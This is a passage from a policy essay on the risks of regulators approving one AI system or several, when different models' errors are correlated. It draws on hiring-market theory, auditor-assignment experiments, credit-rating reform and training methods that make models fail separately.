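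Kim and Goel both used baselines that ignore how difficult each question is. If all models get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, they will agree more often than expected from their accuracies, even if nothing else connects them. Jo and colleagues also list Gorecki and Hardt's *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) among the studies that compare models against some notion of independence.

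A formula that Ghanem takes from work by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 makes this precise. The chance that two systems both fail on a case is

(average of b) × (average of t) + Cov(b, t)

where b and t are the two systems' chances of failing on a particular case, and the covariance is positive if they tend to find the same cases hard. Suppose that both systems fail on 1% of easy cases and 41% of hard ones, and that one case in ten is hard. Each then has an overall error rate of 5%. Even if they err independently on any given case, both fail on 1.7% of cases instead of the 0.25% that their averages suggest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.3, produced entirely by difficulty.

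Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each answer's difficulty together. Much of the correlation on Helm disappeared, and some pairs of models went from a strong positive correlation to a slightly negative one.

Their second experiment shows why this is inconclusive. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share designs and data. The correlation emerged as the researchers added models from other companies. The method rates a question as hard when models miss it, so it will treat a blind spot shared by all the models as a hard question. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any correlation.

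Some shared structure remained among the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard. They fell into two groups, which matched their developers and model families more closely than their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models on HELM were nearly independent or so similar that the method could not detect the similarity.

The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring the danger. As Knight and Leveson put it, in operation "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". A hundred banks that approve the same bad loan lose the same money whether the loan was hard to judge or their models had the same flaw. But if the loan was hard for everyone, replacing some of the models will not help much, and human lenders might have approved it too, so the mandate would have added little to the danger. If the models share a flaw that people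 do not have, the mandate has increased the danger, and a different kind of check could catch the error.

A leaderboard that compares AI models only with each other cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Human answers to the same questions are also needed, because an experienced nurse may find a case easy even when every model gets it wrong.

### The strongest models and regulated products

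The evidence is good enough to conclude that models from different companies do not fail independently. In programming and multiple-choice tests, they fail together more often than their error rates alone would predict, and in the trading experiment they also departed from the obvious trade in similar ways. Adding a different model usually gives some protection, and more than adding a second copy of the first. But the gain is often less than half of what it would be if the models failed independently. Kohli similarly found that a panel of nine models was worth about two independent ones. One very good model may also do better than a vote.

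It is less clear how far the results apply to the strongest current models. Kim and Goel tested models released by early 2025, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier systems. Ron and colleagues used newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but on a single programming problem, and better models have come out since. The newest systems make fewer mistakes, so researchers need harder or much larger tests to find enough shared mistakes to study. Most of the evidence suggests that greater capability has not made models fail more independently, but there is too little evidence on today's best models to estimate reliably how correlated their failures are.

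None of these experiments tested products that an authority had certified. A certified product may add its own data, thresholds and safeguards to a model, which could make two products built on the same model less alike. Even identical software can perform differently from one hospital to another, as the sepsis alarm did. Certification could also make products more alike, because developers will adjust them to pass the same assessment. The studies of CVs, Colombian law and trading come closest to regulated work, but none of them required a professional to follow the system's answer.

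*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that systems fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, independence would mean that they fail together once in 100 million, and a regulator would need several hundred million test cases to confirm it. It would be much easier to show that they are not independent. If their failures had a correlation of 0.5, the two systems would fail together about five times in the first 100,000 cases.

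## One approved system or several, and how to write the rule

Different AI systems make many of the same mistakes, so a regulator who approves several gets less protection than if their errors were independent. Approving several can also reduce accuracy if the best system is clearly better than the rest. The choice between one system and several depends on how much better the best one is, how strongly the systems' errors are correlated, and how fast harm grows as more institutions fail together.

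### A better ranking that leaves two employers worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) make the best-known theoretical argument against sharing one system, and it does not depend on disasters. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, they study two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate on its list still available.

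Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C. A is much the best and the other two are almost equal, so a firm cares only about getting A. In the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the probability of a ranking is proportional to

φ^(−d)

where d is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ measures accuracy. If φ is 2 for the firms' own rankings, the correct order ABC has a probability of 8/21. ACB and BAC, which get one pair wrong, have 4/21 each, BCA and CAB have 2/21 each, and CBA has 1/21. A firm's own ranking therefore puts A first 57.1% of the time. Let φ be 2.2 for the shared algorithm, which then puts A first 60.2% of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring A.

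| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. But if both firms use it, each hires A 43.8% of the time, less than the 44.2% if both used their own rankings.

The reason is that a second private ranking gives A a second chance. When both firms share a ranking, neither firm hires A if that ranking puts A last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With private rankings, A goes unhired only if the first firm picks B and the second prefers C to A, or the first picks C and the second prefers B to A. The chance of this is 6/21 × 5/21 + 3/21 × 7/21, or 11.6%.

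Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under the Mallows model, however accurate two firms' private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms will rationally adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

The loss is usually small, though, and occurs only in a narrow range. In this example, sharing becomes better for both firms once the algorithm puts A first more than about 62% of the time. In another of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, sharing reduces the total value of the people hired by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, they found a case in which sharing gives each firm 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

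A mandate would widen the range. If the algorithm put A first less than about 59% of the time, at least one of the two firms would keep its own ranking, but a mandate would forbid that. An algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own rankings would leave A unhired 14.3% of the time instead of 11.6%.

### The case for sharing one algorithm

Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture with Hedden. They examine three objections: that a shared algorithm shuts people out, distorts their efforts to improve their prospects, and wastes information. They reject the first, mainly because the number of jobs is the same whichever algorithms employers use.

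Hedden and Raghavan think there are considerations on both sides of the objection about effort. A rejected applicant may have no way to do better at the next firm if it uses the same score, but a sensible algorithm would respond to things that applicants can change, such as their education. A single algorithm also gives everyone one target to game. In a model they discuss, gaming one measure raises an applicant's score a lot on that measure and not at all on the others, while real improvement raises every score a little. If the shared algorithm averages many different ones, gaming any one of them helps the applicant less.

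Averaging is also Hedden and Raghavan's main answer to the objection about information. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which every firm estimated each candidate's quality with some error. Firms hired better people when each had its own estimate than when all shared one estimate of the same accuracy. But they did best when they all used the average of the separate estimates, because every hiring decision then used all the information. Hedden and Raghavan call this an ensemble, and admit that building one may be impractical because somebody has to pay for all the separate estimates first.

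The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared algorithm can stop people from learning. Suppose users choose between two options and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees the same record abandons it, and no new evidence arrives to correct the mistake. Groups with separate records are less likely to make this mistake together. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, such groups identify the better option more often. They add that the problem shrinks if even a small share of users depart from the recommendation.

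They mostly analyze hiring and leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. They extend the argument about a fixed number of places to lending, because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. This helps to answer the worry about borrowers who cannot get credit anywhere, but it doesn't protect the banks, which would all lose money in the same year if they lent their fixed amounts to the same type of bad borrower.

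The argument about averaging carries over to finance only in part. Suppose three systems each err 5% of the time, independently. If a third of the institutions use each system, all of them fail together once in 8,000 rounds. If every institution follows a majority vote of the three, the error rate falls to 0.7%, but every error affects all the institutions, so they all fail together once in 138 rounds. The vote is better by most measures, since it produces far fewer errors and the number of institutions failing per round varies less (with 100 institutions, the standard deviation is 8.5 instead of 12.6). A regulator should still prefer the split if a total failure would be much worse than several partial ones.

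Hedden and Raghavan also rely on competition, but this part of their defence fails under a mandate. They argue that if all of a firm's rivals use one algorithm, the firm can profit by finding good candidates the algorithm overlooks. They cite a result that when firms can choose freely, the best achievable outcome is at most twice as good as the actual one, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Both results assume that a firm can use another system when the shared one serves it badly. A mandate removes that freedom or makes it harder to exercise, and neither result includes the extra harm of simultaneous failure.

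The points about gaming and learning do apply here, and more strongly. Fraudsters have more to gain from a trick that works at every bank, and a lender that always follows the approved system never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### One system or four for 100 institutions

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 institutions and can approve either one system or four. In each round, every institution faces the same type of case and follows its system, which is right for all its users or wrong for all of them. The four systems have the same error rate p, each serves 25 institutions, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The standard deviation of the number of institutions in error is

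100 √[p(1 − p)(1 + 3r) / 4]

With a single system it is 100 √[p(1 − p)]. Calculating the chances in the last three columns of the table requires one more assumption about how errors cluster. For the correlated systems, the assumption is that the four act as one system in 60% of rounds and independently in the rest.

| Approved systems | Average errors | Standard deviation | Chance that 25 or more fail | Chance that 50 or more fail | Chance that all fail |
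|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, wrong 5% of the time | 5 | 21.8 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four, wrong 5%, independent | 5 | 10.9 | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Four, wrong 5%, correlation 0.6 | 5 | 18.2 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| One, wrong 3% of the time | 3 | 17.1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |

If the four systems were independent, they would be the safest choice for a regulator who mainly fears a general collapse. At a correlation of 0.6, the single better system is at least as good in every column. The two options have equal standard deviations at a correlation of about 0.48. So a modest advantage in accuracy, 3% against 5%, can outweigh the benefit of four suppliers.

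Having several systems also makes partial failures more common, because any one of them can go wrong. With four independent systems, at least 25 institutions fail together in almost one round in five. That is tolerable if the other 75 can take over the work, but not if the failure of 25 banks is enough to start a panic.

The assumptions mostly overstate the benefit of a longer list. Institutions rarely divide equally among suppliers. If 70 of them chose one system and ten chose each of the others, the standard deviation for independent systems would rise from 10.9 to 15.7. But the spread in every row would be smaller if institutions sometimes overruled their system.

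The best argument for hesitating to approve a single system is that the regulator's estimate of its accuracy may be wrong. Epic's sepsis alarm did much worse at Michigan than its developer had reported. If the system with the supposed 3% error rate was really wrong 6% of the time, it would be the worst choice in the table on both average errors and standard deviation. An authority should therefore want strong evidence of a large advantage before approving only one product, and want to know r before relying on four.

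### Testing for shared errors

An authority can estimate the correlation by running all the candidates on the same hidden cases with known answers. A test of 2,000 cases can be enough. If two products each miss 5% of them, they will share about 5 misses if their errors are independent and about 62 if the correlation is 0.6.

The results could change which products the authority approves. Suppose it has already approved a product that misses 5% of cases and is considering two others as a second check on the same decisions. The first candidate also misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.6 with those of the approved product. The second misses 7%, independently of the approved product. The first is more accurate, but pairing it with the approved product would let 3.1% of cases through, compared with only 0.35% for the second. The authority would still need to set a minimum standard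 of accuracy, because a product that guesses at random would also make its errors independently of the approved one.

Checking that suppliers are separate companies is easier than running the test, but it is a poor substitute because separate companies often build on the same data or models. Ghanem expects more independence from a tool that works by another method. In software security, for example, a program that checks code against fixed rules does not share a learned model's blind spots, at least for the types of fault its rules cover. A regulator therefore has a reason to keep a place on the list for a different kind of product, even if its overall score is lower.

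Common testing requires somebody to collect the cases, settle the right answers and replace the cases as developers learn what is in them. Ofcom dropped its planned test partly because of the cost. Any mistake in the answer key can also spread to every product, because developers will adjust their products to agree with the key. The authority should give the cases to experienced professionals to see which ones are hard for everybody.

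### Requiring an outcome instead of a product

A rule can require a result and leave the method open. For example, it might require lenders to keep wrong approvals below 3% rather than to use an approved credit model. A lender could then replace faulty software the same week it discovered the fault. Such a rule would also restore the freedom to look elsewhere, which Hedden and Raghavan's defence depends on.

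The regulator must be able to measure the outcome, which is fairly easy for common errors. If inspectors check 400 of a lender's decisions, they should find about 12 mistakes at an error rate of 3% and about 20 at 5%, a difference they would usually notice. But no inspection of mortgage securities in ordinary years would have shown how they would behave in a slump, when losses occur everywhere at once.

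An outcome rule does not guarantee variety either. Lenders may all buy the same popular model anyway, just as many investors kept using credit ratings after US regulators replaced them in the rules. Lenders will also ask the regulator exactly what counts as compliance. If the regulator says that one product always complies, most lenders will choose it, and the rule will work much like a mandate. An outcome rule is probably best where errors are frequent, visible and quick to appear, as in fraud detection or routine insurance claims.

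### Choosing and paying the verifier

Where the law relies on private verifiers, it can bar the companies they assess from choosing and paying them. The best evidence for this rule comes from a two-year experimental test of it in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hired and paid. A report cost about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking all the required samples, so some auditors were evidently not taking them. The pollution regulator believed the reports were unreliable and hardly used them.

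The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees. Independent engineers repeated 20% of these auditors' readings at unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings agreed with the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

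Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The reform reduced these false readings by about 80%. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most, since they faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which is good evidence that the incentives changed their behaviour rather than that the reform attracted more honest firms.

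Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, for example, a factory could still bribe its assigned auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor who hoped to be rehired would still profit from a reputation for leniency. A legislature that adopted only random assignment, the cheapest part, should not expect the full effect.

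The experiment also dealt with dishonesty rather than shared error. The engineers who repeated the readings used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. If those procedures had missed a pollutant, the two sets of readings would still have agreed and the auditors would have earned their bonuses. For AI verifiers, the repeat assessment should therefore use a different method from the original, at least sometimes. It will also be harder to carry out, because nobody can measure a model's safety as directly as smoke from a chimney.

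### The American plan to assign rating agencies

The US Senate voted for a similar reform of credit ratings in May 2010. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* reproduces the text. An issuer of structured securities could no longer have chosen the agency that gave the first rating. It would have applied to a new board, drawn mostly from the investment industry, and the board would have picked a qualified agency by lottery, rotation or another method that did not depend on the issuer's preference. The board would have evaluated every agency each year and could have sent more work to those that performed well.

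The SEC estimated in 2011 that the three largest rating agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding ratings of structured products. A lottery could have spread new deals among more agencies, so that one agency's mistake reached fewer securities, a benefit the Gujarat researchers did not need from their lottery. The calculation with four systems assumed this kind of equal division, which markets seldom produce. Rewarding good performance would have worked against this division by moving business back to a few leaders. That may be worthwhile if the leaders are better, but the proposed evaluation would have compared each agency's accuracy with the others', which might also have encouraged agencies to keep their ratings similar.

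The plan had an obvious gap, because an issuer that disliked the assigned rating could have bought others. Issuers would have had to disclose whether the board had chosen the agency, so investors could have told the ratings apart. But if a capital rule accepted the highest rating, or any one rating, issuers would still have had a reason to pay a lenient agency for another.

In Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), Congress told the SEC to study the plan and then set up some system of assignment "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". The SEC was to use the Senate's version unless it found a better one. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a law firm's summary, the SEC sent its study to Congress in December 2012. Its main recommendation was a roundtable, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted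 the plan, although the instruction was still in the Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

The SEC also asked about letting any agency rate a new security and having the investors who bought it decide which agencies received the fees. This would have rewarded useful research, but only if investors wanted accurate ratings. Before the crisis, some insurers knowingly bought overrated bonds because they could hold less capital against them, and they could have directed the fees to the agencies that made this possible. A lottery does not depend on anyone's motives in this way. For AI verifiers, a lottery would need enough qualified organisations to draw from, and some types of risk may currently have only one or two.

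### Training models to fail separately

Developers can also try to build models that make different mistakes. Cohen and colleagues study mathematically how to train several accurate models from one body of data so that they rarely all fail on the same case.

Giving each model its own share of the data is the simplest method. If a model trained on one share has a 10% chance of misjudging a particular applicant, three models trained on separate shares have a 0.1% chance of all misjudging that applicant.

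Another method trains every model on all the data but changes the random choices that the training program makes along the way. This helps when a mistake comes from those choices and not from the data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for most datasets, the chance that all k models misjudge a given case is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

where q is one model's chance of misjudging the case, and must be below a half. The other quantity, ρ, measures how often the model's answer would change if it had the same random choices but fresh data. With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.8%. The result is a little surprising, because it means that a training method whose answers hardly depend on the particular data can produce models that fail separately. But such methods need a great deal of data, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that splitting the data is usually more practical.

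Splitting the data also leaves each model with less to learn from. In the simplest setting that Cohen and colleagues study, training on a quarter of the data makes the guaranteed upper limit on the error rate about four times as high. Suppose that a model trained on all the data errs 3% of the time, and that four models trained on separate quarters each err 12% of the time, independently. For an applicant who can try all four lenders, the chance that all of them are wrong falls from 3% to 0.02%. The regulator of 100 banks gains much less. The standard deviation of the number of errors falls only from 17.1 to 16.2, while the average number rises from 3 to 12.

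Actual losses from splitting may be smaller, especially where data is plentiful. But the theory assumes that developers train models from scratch. Many certified products will instead adapt the same large model, and using separate data at the last stage will not remove errors inherited from it. Splitting seems most useful where a public body controls the data. A health service could give different developers different sets of records, as long as each set was large enough to include patients with rare conditions.

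### Decisions made without the tool

A rule can require institutions to decide a small random sample of cases without the approved system. This gives the regulator a comparison group, which would otherwise disappear once everybody used the system. The sample also provides departures from the system's recommendations, which allow people to discover a mistake, according to Hedden and Raghavan's analysis.

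The people who decide these cases must not see the system's answer first. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who has read that answer is no longer independent of it. Medicare's imaging trial hid its software's ratings in this way for the first six months.

If the institutions make a million decisions a year and set aside 2% of them for people to make, that is 20,000 cases. If people err 8% of the time and the system 5%, the sample causes about 600 additional errors a year. Letting those errors stand would be hard to justify in medicine, so a second clinician could compare the first clinician's answer with the system's before anyone acts on either. In lending, the sample has to include some loans that the system would refuse, because a lender can't learn whether an applicant would have repaid a loan that was never made.

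Sampling also keeps people in practice for an outage. A fallback that nobody has used for three years may not work when it is needed. Even the second method of encryption on Estonia's identity cards needed a lot of testing before the country could rely on it. The rule should state in advance that decisions made by the fallback are valid, and for how long. Otherwise, a hospital may stop treating patients rather than risk not being paid, even if its staff could manage without the software.

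### Updates and expiry dates

Staggered updates limit the damage from a new fault. Suppose 100 institutions use the same system, and an update contains a serious fault that users notice within two weeks. If all the institutions install the update on the same night, the fault affects all 100. If ten install it first and the others wait two weeks, it affects only ten. The rule must then recognise both versions while the others wait, and the institutions should take turns going first.

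Meanwhile, the other 90 keep the faults the update was meant to repair. Staggering is therefore a poor choice for urgent security fixes, because attackers can study the repair and exploit the flaw against those who have not installed it. Staggering also does little about errors that take a long time to discover. The sepsis alarm had been in use for about three years before researchers published its failings, and no regulator would hold back an update for that long.

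An expiry date forces the authority to review a product again and reverses the usual burden of proof, since the product leaves the list unless somebody shows that it still works. But renewal helps only if the evidence behind it is good. Gujarat's pollution regulator had to recertify every audit team every two years, and auditors could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. These safeguards were already in force when 29% of readings were false. Before renewing a certificate, an authority should ask for results from actual use, including the sample decided without the tool, rather than just repeat the original assessment. It should also stagger expiry dates so that a delay in its own office doesn't leave every institution without an approved system.

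### Supervising a supplier that everyone uses

Financial regulators already supervise some technology companies because so many banks depend on them. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets bank regulators examine firms that do certain work for banks. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let European supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical, based partly on how hard it would be to replace, and then inspect it and recommend changes. The Act also requires banks and insurers to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. Britain has a similar power to designate critical suppliers.

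These arrangements deal mainly with outages and cyberattacks. A cloud company can pass every inspection while a credit model on its servers misjudges the same borrowers at fifty banks. But the register is worth copying for certified AI, because a single bank cannot see how many others rely on the same system. It would have to name the product, the underlying model, the main sources of data and any shared database. Estonia and other countries had bought certified cards without knowing that they contained the same faulty software, and they could not have learned this from a list of product names.
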